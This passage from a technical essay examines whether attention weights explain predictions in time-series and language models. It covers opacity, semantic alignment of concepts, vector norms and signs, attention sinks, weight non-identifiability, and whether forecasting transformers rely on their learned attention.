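| 90, 90, 90, 90 | All four | 40 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 120, 80, 80, 80 | The first | 40 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |

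The first two machines have the same heatmap, although one has ten times the thermal stress of the other. If the layer scores each step from its own reading alone, identical readings get identical scores, and the softmax gives each step a weight of 0.25 whatever the network has learned. The last two machines have the same thermal stress but very different heatmaps.

The equal weights may also be entirely faithful. Suppose the value at each step is the excess over 80 degrees, and the final layer multiplies the weighted average by four. The model then computes thermal stress exactly, as 4 × 1 = 4 for the first machine and 4 × 10 = 40 for the second. All four steps count equally, and leave-one-out would also show this, because removing any one of them has the same effect. The engineer still can't tell from the heatmap which machine is 1 degree over 80 and which is 10 degrees over.

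This is a limitation of the weights, not of everything an attention model can show. Choi and colleagues' method would multiply each weight by its value and by four, so each step would contribute 1 for the first machine and 10 for the second. But these contributions are easy to read only because we defined the value as the excess temperature. In a trained network, the value would be a learned vector.

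### Structural and semantic opacity

De Felice and colleagues separate two reasons why a model can be hard to understand. Structural opacity means that its computations are hard to understand, such as what its recurrent states, filters or attention weights do. Semantic opacity means that those computations are hard to express in the concepts an expert uses.

They take the distinction partly from Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, which calls the structural kind "access opacity". Facchini and Termine trace semantic opacity in neural networks to the purpose of the networks' parameters. Training sets the parameters to values that make the prediction error small, and the values have no standard meaning beyond that.

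Facchini and Termine argue that neither form of opacity is necessary or sufficient for the other, so removing one can leave the other in place. Suppose a model updates its state by the rule

z₁(t + 1) = 0.9 z₁(t) + 0.2 z₂(t)

The engineer could work through this by hand and still not know whether z₁ stands for heat, wear or the time of day. Conversely, a deep network might output an accurate figure for thermal stress, a concept she understands, through a computation she can't follow. An attention heatmap reduces structural opacity a little by showing one step of the computation, but it doesn't show what the vectors in that step stand for.

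Facchini and Termine add that structural opacity can cause semantic opacity, because people can't easily assign meaning to parts of a model that they can't inspect. Tools that expose a model's computations may therefore indirectly reduce semantic opacity, and De Felice and colleagues accept that such tools could suggest which concepts to look for.

Opacity also depends on who is using the model. Facchini and Termine point out that a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree, which textbooks usually present as transparent, as opaque as a deep network, because neither describes the biological mechanism. The same reasoning can favour attention. An electricity grid operator already thinks in hours of the day, so a heatmap over 24 hourly tokens, like Akamatsu and Yamanaka's, may come close to the operator's own concepts. An attention weight on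 time step 47 is much less useful to the clinician De Felice and colleagues describe.

### Why an embedding dimension need not stand for a concept

The engineer might hope to look inside the vectors and find one number that tracks thermal stress. There is a mathematical reason not to expect this. In a transformer, one attention head produces the output

A X W_V W_O

where A is the table of attention weights and X holds the input vectors. The matrix W_V turns these into value vectors, and W_O turns the weighted averages into the head's output. Now take any invertible matrix R, replace W_V with W_V R, and replace W_O with R⁻¹ W_O. The output becomes

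A X W_V R R⁻¹ W_O = A X W_V W_O

Every value vector has changed, but the output is the same for every input. The attention weights are also the same, because they depend only on queries and keys. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that individual value directions are not uniquely identifiable. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) shows that rotating queries and keys in the same way also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

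Suppose a value vector contains a temperature excess of 10 and a vibration level of 2, and the network multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 1 to get an output of 3 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 32. An equivalent network could store their sum, 12, and their difference, 8, and multiply those by 2 and 1, giving 2 × 12 + 1 × 8 = 32. An engineer could name both numbers in the first network, but would probably have no name for temperature plus vibration. The two networks give the same output for every temperature and vibration level, so training that only compares predictions with outcomes can't distinguish them.

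This argument covers the vectors inside an attention head. Other parts of a network apply a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, which can give individual coordinates a special role. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether networks store information in single neurons, in linear combinations of them or in more complicated forms. It cites evidence that a single neuron in a language model can carry meaningful information, so a dimension can stand for a concept, though it need not.

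The second network in the example also retains the temperature excess, since half the sum of its two numbers is still 10. Researchers look for such combinations with a probe, a simple model trained to read a concept from a network's hidden states. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) probed large pretrained models for seven general patterns, including trends and sudden shifts in level, in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*. De Felice and colleagues regard any match found this way as incidental, because neither the architecture nor the training objective enforces it.

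*What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) gives some idea of how uneven the match with experts' concepts can be. The study examined Toto, a transformer that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as request latency and disk usage. For each of four labels that describe a series, it compared a linear probe on Toto's hidden states with the best of four models trained on the raw readings. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes.

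| Label | Probe on Toto | Best model on raw readings |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system takes a reading | 0.766 | 0.633 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 |
| Part of the system (application, infrastructure or database) | 0.484 | 0.482 |
| Number of variables in the series | 0.471 | 0.961 |

The first two labels were easier to read from Toto's hidden states than from the raw data, but the other two were not. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models trained on raw readings were non-linear and learned from only 500 series, while the probe used a representation that Toto had learned from other data. Three of the raw-data models also had direct access to the number of variables.

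Mavani and colleagues then tested whether Toto's forecasts use a concept that a probe can read. They trained a probe for burstiness, which measures how far a series is about to jump from its usual level. They then mixed hidden states from series that were about to jump into those of series that were about to stay calm. As intended, this raised the probe's estimate of burstiness more than mixing in states from random series did, but the forecasts did not consistently become burstier. The random series may have differed from the others in more than burstiness. However, when they matched the series more carefully in a second model, the probe's estimate again moved without a consistent improvement in the forecasts. An engineer who finds a direction for thermal stress in a network therefore can't assume that the network's prediction depends on it.

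### Semantic alignment of variables

De Felice and colleagues want models whose internal variables and mechanisms match the ones an expert reasons with. They call this semantic alignment, and their definition treats variables and mechanisms separately. A later section covers the design they propose.

For variables, they distinguish instantaneous concepts from dynamic ones. An instantaneous concept is a snapshot of the system at time t, such as whether the machine is overheating. A dynamic concept is one whose future the expert wants to predict, such as thermal stress. Write Cₜᵁ for an instantaneous concept, Cₜᶻ for a dynamic one, and x≤ₜ for all readings up to time t. The model's encoder produces a variable Uₜ from those readings, and its later layers produce a variable Zₜ₊₁ for the next step. The variables are aligned with the concepts if, at every time t,

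P(Uₜ = Cₜᵁ | x≤ₜ) = 1

P(Zₜ₊₁ = Cₜ₊₁ᶻ | x≤ₜ) = 1

Given the readings so far, the model's snapshot variable and its variable for the next step must both equal the expert's concept with certainty.

The second condition has no counterpart in models of still images or single sentences. De Felice and colleagues warn that without it, alignment could decay exponentially over time. They don't derive this, but compounding errors could cause it. For example, if each update overstates thermal stress by 2%, the error compounds to about 61% after 24 steps. If each update instead adds a fixed error, the total error grows only linearly.

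### Semantic alignment of mechanisms

A model could represent overheating, stress and degradation correctly but connect them through a large network that nobody can follow. De Felice and colleagues therefore add a condition on mechanisms, by which they mean the rules that relate one variable to another. They write a mechanism as the probability distribution of an output variable given an input variable, and call it aligned if

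P(V_out | V_in) ∈ M⁽ʰ⁾

Here M⁽ʰ⁾ is the set of all rules the expert would accept. She doesn't need to know the exact rule. For example, the engineer may have no formula for degradation but be sure that more thermal stress never means less wear. M⁽ʰ⁾ then contains every rule in which wear stays level or rises with stress, and excludes any rule in which wear peaks at a stress of 20 and then falls.

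A plain attention layer can break even this simple requirement. Suppose two steps have excess temperatures of 40 and 0, and the layer uses the excess as the value and one tenth of it as the score. The scores are 4 and 0, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average is 39.3. If the second excess rises to 20, thermal stress goes up from 40 to 60, but the weights shift to 0.88 and 0.12 and the average drops to 37.6. If the final layer predicts wear from this average, a hotter machine appears to wear less. The heatmap would show the new weights correctly, but the engineer could not tell from it that the layer follows a rule they would reject.

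### How demanding the definition is

The condition on variables requires exact equality. If thermal stress is 40 and the model's variable is 39.9, the variable isn't aligned, just as it wouldn't be at 7. De Felice and colleagues had already relaxed a stricter ideal, which required the two to be indistinguishable across every possible history. But they also present their definition as a necessary condition for semantic interpretability in temporal models. Taken literally, it would exclude practically any network that learns a continuous quantity like thermal stress from data, though a network that learns a yes-or-no concept such as overheating is more likely to meet it.

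The definition also assumes that the readings up to time t determine the dynamic concept at time t + 1. Thermal stress doesn't meet this assumption. After four readings of 90, the stress is 40. A fifth reading of 80 would leave it at 40, but one of 95 would raise it to 55, and no model can predict with certainty which will happen. We could define the concept at t + 1 as the stress accumulated up to t, but then the model wouldn't be forecasting anything. Using the expected stress would work better, although an engineer may not think in expected values.

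In another respect, the definition is too loose. De Felice and colleagues suggest that when a model's variable and the concept take different kinds of values, a translation function τ could connect them, so that alignment means τ(Zₜ) = Cₜ. This sensibly allows for different units. If the model's variable records a stress of 72 in Fahrenheit degrees and the concept is 40 in Celsius degrees, τ only has to divide by 1.8. But they don't limit how complicated τ can be. A network that only stored the raw readings would count as aligned with the stress accumulated so far, because τ could add up the excess.

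In a related result, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the function connecting them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they perfectly matched untrained language models with random parameters to an algorithm for identifying a sentence's indirect object. A useful definition of a match therefore has to restrict the connecting function.

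Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, offer an intermediate definition. In its simplest version, each interpretable variable must depend on only one concept and must consistently rise or consistently fall with it on average, which allows for random noise. A stress variable in degrees Fahrenheit would pass, as would one that is slightly off. A stored raw reading would fail, because it can change from 90 to 120 while thermal stress stays at 40, as the second and third machines in the table show. The definition does not require variables to stay aligned from one time step to the next, so it would need a relaxed form of De Felice and colleagues' second condition. Even so, it seems a better starting point than exact equality.

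### Objections to requiring alignment

Many researchers would say that a model doesn't need to contain the expert's concepts, because the expert can supply them. If a heatmap highlights four hours, the engineer can look up the readings, see 90 instead of 81, and work out the thermal stress herself. De Felice and colleagues answer that this leaves the user to connect the explanation to her own concepts, with no guarantee that a connection exists. They also argue that an explanation method is a model separate from the predicting one, so the patterns it finds may not be the ones behind the prediction. This second objection is fair for methods applied after training, but it doesn't apply to attention weights, which are part of the predicting model.

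The stronger reply is that a highlighted region can fit several concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a heatmap that highlights the pixels of a red sports car. The highlighted pixels don't show whether the classifier responded to a car, to the colour red or to sportiness, so they don't let a reader predict how it would treat other images. A window of time is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a patient's heart rate rose, their blood pressure fell and a nurse gave them a drug within three highlighted hours. A doctor may read the window as the onset of tachycardia when the model responded to the drug.

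As with faithfulness, this matters less if a doctor only uses the heatmap to find the part of a record worth reading. But if she wants to check the model's reasoning, her interpretation of the window isn't evidence of what the model did. De Felice and colleagues accept part of this, saying that explanations applied after training can give qualitative insight, suggest hypotheses and help people spot biases in the data.

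Alignment is harder to insist on when the inputs already mean something to the expert. De Felice and colleagues concede that exposing a model's mechanism is enough if its input variables are the concepts the expert reasons with. This concession applies to some of the models in the previous section. RETAIN's contributions belong to named diagnoses and drugs, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer has separate weights for variables such as holidays and promotions. De Felice and colleagues cite both models when they criticise attention for operating on embeddings and time indices, but don't mention these features. Their criticism fits the weights on visits and time steps better than it fits the contributions.

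The concession doesn't help with raw signals such as Rizal and Kim's pulse recording, where a single reading means little to a doctor. Named inputs can also be insufficient. Heart rate is a meaningful concept, but the onset of tachycardia is a pattern across many heart rate readings.

A more practical problem is the work of labelling. Matching a model to an expert's concepts usually means training it on labels for them, possibly at every time step. In the machine example, a formula gives the labels for thermal stress directly, but then the model hardly needs to learn it. Labelling takes the most work for concepts that have no formula, such as a doctor's judgement that a patient is deteriorating.

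De Felice and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the labelling work for experts. Language models could propose and label concepts, known relations between concepts could replace some labels, and experts could label only every nth time step. They also point to Steerling-8B, a concept-based language model that performs as well as models trained on 2 to 16 times as much data. This result is encouraging about scale, but it comes from text rather than time series. Labelling every nth step should work for wear, which changes slowly, but hourly labels could easily miss an onset that lasts ten minutes. Labels that don't come from the expert may also not mean what she assumes. Marconato and colleagues warn that an existing dataset can use a familiar name for a concept but define it differently from the user.

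Requiring alignment might also make predictions less accurate, since a model restricted to an expert's concepts can't use information that those concepts leave out. De Felice and colleagues think people overstate this trade-off, and cite concept-based models for static data that performed as well as ordinary networks. Where the concepts are incomplete, they suggest adding a separate path that carries other information to the output. This can restore accuracy, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction. They acknowledge that information can bypass the concepts, and leave controlling this in temporal models as an open problem. Their paper reports no experiments, so its argument that alignment would be useful is stronger than its argument that alignment would reduce accuracy only slightly.

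## Does a weight on a time step measure that time step's influence?

A heatmap over hours may suit a grid operator who thinks in hours, but she still needs to know whether the darkest hour is the one that most affected the forecast. An attention weight multiplies a vector inside the network, and a large weight on the vector for 15:00 doesn't guarantee that the reading taken at 15:00 had a large effect.

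### A hidden state carries earlier readings

Take a very simple recurrent encoder that keeps 80% of its old state at each step and adds 20% of the new reading:

h(t) = 0.8 h(t − 1) + 0.2 x(t)

The state starts at zero, and every reading is 1 except for a spike of 10 at step 3. Applying the rule at each step means that the reading at step k adds 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ × x(k) to the state at step 10. If the attention layer puts all its weight on step 10, the heatmap has a single dark cell, but the hidden state there, 1.27, comes from all ten readings.

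| Source | Amount in h(10) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spike at step 3 | 0.2 × 0.8⁷ × 10 ≈ 0.42 | 33% |
| Reading at step 10 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 16% |
| The other eight readings | 0.65 | 51% |

The spike has twice the influence of the highlighted reading, although step 3 has a weight of zero. The spike would still have more influence than the current reading at step 13.

The heatmap's accuracy depends on what the encoder has learned. If the encoder kept 20% of its state and took 80% from the new reading, the spike would add only about 0.0001 by step 10, and the heatmap would be nearly right. An LSTM recalculates these proportions at every step, so nobody can tell from the architecture alone how many earlier steps a hidden state reflects.

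The answer also depends on what we mean by influence. Replacing the spike at step 3 with an ordinary reading of 1 lowers the state by 0.38, while replacing the reading at step 10 with 1 changes nothing, because it is already 1. The gradient ranks the two steps the other way, because it measures how sensitive the state is to a small change in a reading and doesn't account for how large the reading is. A small increase at step 10 moves the state almost five times as much as the same increase at step 3. Attention also ranks step 10 above step 3.

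RETAIN avoids this problem by using a linear embedding. The Temporal Fusion Transformer can have it because it applies attention to the output of an LSTM. Transformers without recurrence also mix positions from the second layer on.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, using 408 short texts with an average of 58 tokens. For each vector, they used gradients to estimate how much came from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. That token was still usually the largest single contributor, and most of the rest came from close neighbours. A simple learned mapping could identify the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors. An attention weight on a position in BERT therefore applies mostly to information from that token and its close neighbours.

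Because these shares come from gradients, they may understate the effect of unusual inputs. In the recurrent example, the same method would give step 10 a share of 22% and step 3 a share of 5%, although the spike supplies a third of the state.

### The size of the vectors

Even if each vector described only its own time step, that step's contribution to the average would be its weight multiplied by its value. Suppose two steps have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and values of 0.1 and 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the step with the smaller weight supplies 85% of the output, even though it looks almost white on the heatmap.

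Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each vector after the weight has multiplied it:

‖αf(x)‖

Here α is the weight and f(x) is the value vector transformed by the head's output matrix. In BERT, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around the average for its head, so correcting α for length usually makes a modest difference. In the most variable head, however, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

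The correction mattered most for the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. Earlier work had found that BERT gives them very large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that their vectors are short, so they contribute little. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity correlated with the length of its vector (0.75) but hardly at all with its attention weight (0.06).

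They then used a German-to-English translation model to test whether the corrected measure finds better links between words. In the best layer, the error rate against links drawn by people was 29.8% when they picked the source word with the largest weight and 25.0% when they picked the one with the longest weighted vector. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, respectively. However, agreement with people's links is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

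### Whether a step raised or lowered the prediction

Attention weights have no sign, so the step with the larger weight can lower the score. For example, if two steps have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of −2 and 5, they contribute −1.4 and 1.5 to the score.

A step can also lower the score when its own contribution is positive. The weights must sum to one, so removing a step passes its weight to the others. Let vₜ be the value of step t and c the weighted average of all the values. If we remove step t, rescale the remaining weights and call the new average c₋ₜ, then

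c − c₋ₜ = αₜ / (1 − αₜ) · (vₜ − c)

A step raises the score only if its value is above the average. Removing the first step of the toy example in the first section raised the predicted probability because that step's value was 1, below the average of 1.51. A step whose value equals the average has no effect, whatever its weight.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often this happens in trained networks. For each input, they took the token with the largest explanation weight and measured how the network's confidence in its original answer changed without that token:

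ΔC = (confidence with the token) − (confidence without it)

A positive weight should go with a positive ΔC. If removing the token makes the network more confident, the explanation has presented evidence against the answer as evidence for it, which counts as a violation. They averaged over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

The experiments covered nine datasets, some of text and some of questions about images. The simpler networks had an attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder or image features. Both transformers answered questions about images. The table gives the average share of violations for some of the methods.

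| Explanation | Simpler attention networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, combined over all layers | – | 21.2% |

In the transformers, the attention weights did hardly better than random ones. Multiplying them by vector length helped only a little because length, like an attention weight, has no sign. Multiplying them by the gradient, which does have a sign, helped a great deal.

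Liu and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to the missing sign, but their results suggest that this is only part of the cause. On Yelp reviews, attention alone had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient cut the rate to 16%, but multiplying it by only the gradient's size, which carries no information about direction, cut it to 15%. On AG News, size alone did much better than sign alone, with 7% against 18%. The test counts any rise in confidence, however small, so many violations probably come from high-attention tokens that barely matter, whose removal moves the confidence up or down almost at random.

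Common faithfulness tests can miss this problem. In two of the image networks, attention had a violation rate of about 40% but matched or beat attention × gradient on tests that remove many tokens at once. Removing the other tokens along with the top one masks the top token's wrong sign.

### Different weights, identical output

Brunner and colleagues proved that an attention head's weights on T tokens can vary in at least T − d − 1 dimensions without changing the head's output, where d is the length of its value vectors.

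With four time steps and two-dimensional values, that leaves one direction of freedom.

| | Value vector | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Step 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Step 3 | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Step 4 | (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both sets of weights give (0.5, 0.4), so the rest of the network produces the same output for either set, even though the darkest cell moves from step 1 to step 4.

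The proof treats the weights as free numbers, and *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this ignores how the network computes them. Each score compares a query with a key, so if the keys are fixed, a query of 64 numbers can vary the scores in at most 64 independent ways, however long the sequence is. The layer therefore can't produce many of the alternative weightings, and whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the dimension of the key vectors. This objection is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about detached weights. It leaves fewer realistic alternatives, but we still can't tell from the head's output which weights produced it.

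Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention as a remedy, the forerunner of Naim and Asher's efficient attention. Both methods remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Both columns in the example then become 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, the length of BERT's value vectors. For longer texts, the difference between them grows with the length of the text. Effective attention also lacks the large peak on separator tokens that ordinary attention has in the middle layers.

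Both effective and efficient weights can be negative, and effective weights need not sum to one. Naim and Asher's variant keeps the sum at one and would give weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. But this leaves a weight of 0.3 on step 4, whose value vector is zero.

### Attention sinks

Step 4 resembles an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of weight but contributes little. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to assign weight even when no position is useful. In language models, much of this weight goes to the first token. BERT's separator tokens behave similarly.

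Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much such positions add to a layer's output. If o is that output and v a transformed value vector, the token's contribution weight is

c = α · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, v)

The last factor is 1 if the token's vector points the same way as the output, 0 if it is at right angles, and negative if it points the other way. The contribution weights sum to 1, but unlike attention weights they can be negative.

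In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights for tokens after the first, but only 8% for the first token. Multiplying the attention weight by the direction factor raised the share explained for later tokens to 83%. Direction therefore mattered more than length, the factor Kobayashi and colleagues had added.

A sink still affects the output, however. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors pointed slightly against those of the other tokens. When they shrank the first token's vectors towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They conclude that a sink cancels noise that builds up from many small weights. Suppose the other tokens have an average value of 1 and the sink has a value of −0.2. With a weight of α on the sink, the output is 1 − 1.2α, which reaches zero when α is about 0.83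 and is negative for larger weights.

A position can also matter through the weight it takes from others. In the earlier example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first step supplied only 0.09 of the output of 0.59. Removing it and rescaling the remaining weight to 1 would raise the output to 5. A dark cell on a sink therefore doesn't show that the model is using the sink's content, but removing the sink can still change the output.

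### What corrected measures repair

The corrections described so far fix different faults.

| Measure | Accounts for size | Shows direction | Same for equivalent weights | Traces earlier inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × vector length | Yes | No | No | No |
| Effective attention | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Contribution weights | Yes | Relative to the layer's output | No | No |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | Yes | Relative to the prediction | No | No |
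| Integrated gradients | Yes | Relative to the prediction | Yes | Yes |

For a network with a single attention layer, the score is s = Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ), and its derivative with respect to αₜ is θ · hₜ. Attention × gradient is therefore αₜ(θ · hₜ), which is exactly the term that position t adds to the score. That probably explains why the measure did so well on the simpler networks in Liu and colleagues' test, and less well on transformers, where the path from one attention layer to the output is longer.

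Contribution weights don't determine which of two equivalent heatmaps is right. In the four-step example, the original weights give contributions of 0.49, 0.29, 0.22 and 0, and the alternative weights give 0.24, 0.10, 0.66 and 0. Step 4 contributes nothing in either case, but the largest contribution moves from step 1 to step 3. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found, however, that contribution weights were the best guide to which tokens they could remove from four language models without harming predictions, and ordinary attention weights were the worst. The researchers left sinks out of the main comparison because deleting them does disproportionate damage.

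*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) adds a causal test, which measures each head's effect by transferring its output from one run of the model to another. It then multiplies that effect by the attention weight and the vector length. This reduces the risk of highlighting a head that has no effect. But the test measures the effect of the whole head, so dividing that effect among tokens still relies on weights and lengths.

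Integrated gradients measures influence by adding up the gradient as the input moves from a neutral baseline to its actual values, rather than by reading attention weights. It therefore accounts for every path through the network, including those through hidden states. It also has problems, including a 42% violation rate in transformers.

Transformers usually receive position markers along with the data, so even a method that traces everything back to the input has to decide whether to count the markers. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that passes a prediction's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. It proves that if the model adds a marker to each token and the method ignores it, some of the score is lost. Suppose a reading contributes 1 and its marker contributes 3 to a sum that received a score of 8. The reading should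 get 2 of the 8 and the marker 6. In an electricity forecast, this split separates the influence of unusual demand at 15:00 from the influence of the time being 15:00, which an attention weight can't do. The paper's correction, which gives markers their share of the score, made explanations more faithful in tests on text and images.

### Moving attention in language models

Several studies from 2026 compared attention with a language model's behavior. The most direct, *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026), changed the attention itself. Four heads in GPT-2 small reliably attend from a verb to its subject. In a sentence beginning "The woman by the window is", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to attend only to "window", then checked whether the model preferred a continuation that suits a woman ("amused") or a window ("dusty").

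They put the preference on a scale where 1 matches a sentence containing only the woman and 0 a sentence containing only the window. Redirecting the heads lowered the average over 48 such sentences from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. This effect was not reliably larger than that of redirecting four randomly chosen heads, though it was on a second measure that used the probabilities of all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may also store information about the subject elsewhere.

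A heatmap can also show a pattern that seems to explain a failure but is just as common in successes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied why a model with 7 billion parameters often uses a word it has been told not to use. The forbidden word received more attention than the words "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. The first version of the paper had not measured the rate among successes.

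Rana then replaced parts of the model's computation with the corresponding parts from a run without the instruction. In the successes, replacing the full hidden state at the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average, while replacing the attention output of any single layer changed it by at most 0.10. The instruction's effect was present in the hidden state, but no single layer's attention output accounted for it at that position.

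Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave a smaller model a broken tool and inserted a message once the model was stuck. They measured attention to the message in the last full-attention layer and recorded how often the model gave up on the tool.

| Message | Share of attention | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
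| Technical, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, words scrambled | 0.548 | 8% |

With no message, the model also gave up 8% of the time, so the scrambled message had no effect even though it drew the most attention. Santana and Vico think attention increased with how surprising the wording was. Length may explain part of the order, because among the four readable messages (24, 30, 36 and 42 words), longer ones drew more attention. But length can't explain why the scrambled message drew more attention than the effective one, because both contain the same words.

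Dangal and Shakya compared attention with memory at different distances. Models read four invented facts and had to rank the right name above three others. In OPT, average attention to a token 80 positions back was 82% lower than to one five positions back. Yet the model ranked the right name first in 84% of trials at 80 tokens, compared with 36% at ten. The comparison is imperfect because increasing the distance also spread the facts further apart.

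They regard a comparison between two models as stronger evidence, but it seems to support the opposite conclusion. Attention fell by 90% in a LLaMA model of similar size, more steeply than in OPT, and LLaMA did worse at 80 tokens, with 58.5%. We would expect this if attention did matter.

These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and only two of the experiments changed attention directly. We can't tell from them how often moving attention leaves behaviour unchanged. They do show that a large or suggestive attention weight isn't enough to predict what a model will do.

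### From text to time series

The size and direction of value vectors matter whatever the tokens represent. Any temporal model that averages value vectors can give a large weight to a small vector, or to one that lowers the forecast. Information from different time steps can also mix when a recurrent or convolutional encoder comes before attention, or when attention layers are stacked.

Brunner and colleagues' proof also applies to time steps, but how much freedom it guarantees the weights depends on the choice of token. If a head has 16-dimensional value vectors, its weights over a week of 168 hourly readings can vary in at least 151 dimensions without changing its output. If the designer cuts the same week into 14 patches, the proof no longer guarantees any freedom. Some may remain in practice, because neighbouring steps in a smooth series often have nearly identical value vectors, so weight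 can move between them with almost no change in the output. This is fairly harmless, since the dark area on the heatmap would move by only an hour or two.

These effects may differ in size in a temporal model. The figures for mixing and vector length come from BERT, those for sinks from language models, and Liu and colleagues' violations from text and images. A temporal model could have far more mixing than BERT, because neighbouring readings are often informative together, or far less if its encoder learns to discard earlier readings quickly.

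The softmax makes sinks possible in temporal models but doesn't guarantee them, so their presence also has to be measured. *FLUID* (2026), which presents a transformer for irregularly sampled series, reports one. Average attention was 0.255 on the first 200 samples and 0.155 on the last 200. Adding a gate designed to remove the sink changed these to 0.249 and 0.176, so most of the imbalance remained. Heavy weight on early samples is not enough to establish a sink, because those samples may also be informative. Researchers would have to measure what the samples contribute to tell which is the case. Without that check, a forecaster who sees heavy attention on the first hour could easily mistake a sink for a long memory.

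## Do temporal models depend on their learned attention weights?

Correcting a weight for the size or direction of its vector is worthwhile only if the model uses its learned weights. If replacing them all with equal weights left every forecast unchanged, the original heatmap could not explain any of those forecasts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network with uniform attention weights, which showed only whether a task needs learned weights. Changing the weights in an already trained model shows whether that model relies on them.

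### Linear models that beat transformers

The first serious doubts about forecasting transformers came from a comparison with a much simpler model. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested five transformers against a single linear layer:

x̂ = Wx

Here x holds the last L readings of one variable, x̂ holds the forecasts for the next T steps, and W is a T × L matrix of learned weights. The weight on a past reading depends only on its position, whereas attention computes new weights for every input.

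For electricity use over the next 96 hours, the linear model had a mean squared error of 0.140, compared with 0.193 for the best transformer. Across nine datasets, the best linear version's error was usually 20% to 50% lower. The linear model received 336 past readings and the transformers only 96, but longer inputs tended to make the transformers' forecasts no better or worse.

Zeng and colleagues also simplified Informer, one of the five, in steps. Informer's error on ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, was 0.865. Replacing attention with a linear layer lowered this to 0.613, and reducing the whole model to one linear layer lowered it to 0.400. They then shuffled the input readings at random. On exchange rates, this raised the linear model's error by 27% on average but hardly changed the errors of the three transformer models they tested. A heatmap over days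 means little if the model forecasts just as accurately with the days in random order. On ETTh1, however, shuffling raised the errors of two of the three transformer models by more than 50%.

These transformers mostly used time steps as tokens. PatchTST, which uses patches as tokens, later outperformed the linear models, so whether attention matters needed to be tested again.

### Training with other weights

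Liang and colleagues ran that test on PatchTST and several other transformers. They replaced the table of attention weights in four ways:

- zeros, so that the attention layer adds nothing
- the identity matrix, which makes each token attend only to itself
- an average, which gives each of T tokens a weight of 1/T
- a fixed table that the model learns in training but then applies to every input

In a transformer, a feed-forward network follows each attention layer and processes every token separately. With attention set to zero, this network is the only part of each layer that still has an effect. PatchTST then processes its patches separately until the final layer, which concatenates their vectors and computes the forecast from them.

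In Liang and colleagues' simplest comparison, PatchTST's error was 0.277 both with and without attention. The table gives their fuller results for 96-step forecasts. The ETT datasets contain readings from electricity transformers, taken hourly in the first two and every 15 minutes in the others.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Average | Identity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
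| ETTh2 | 0.306 | 0.295 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| ETTm1 | 0.304 | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| ETTm2 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
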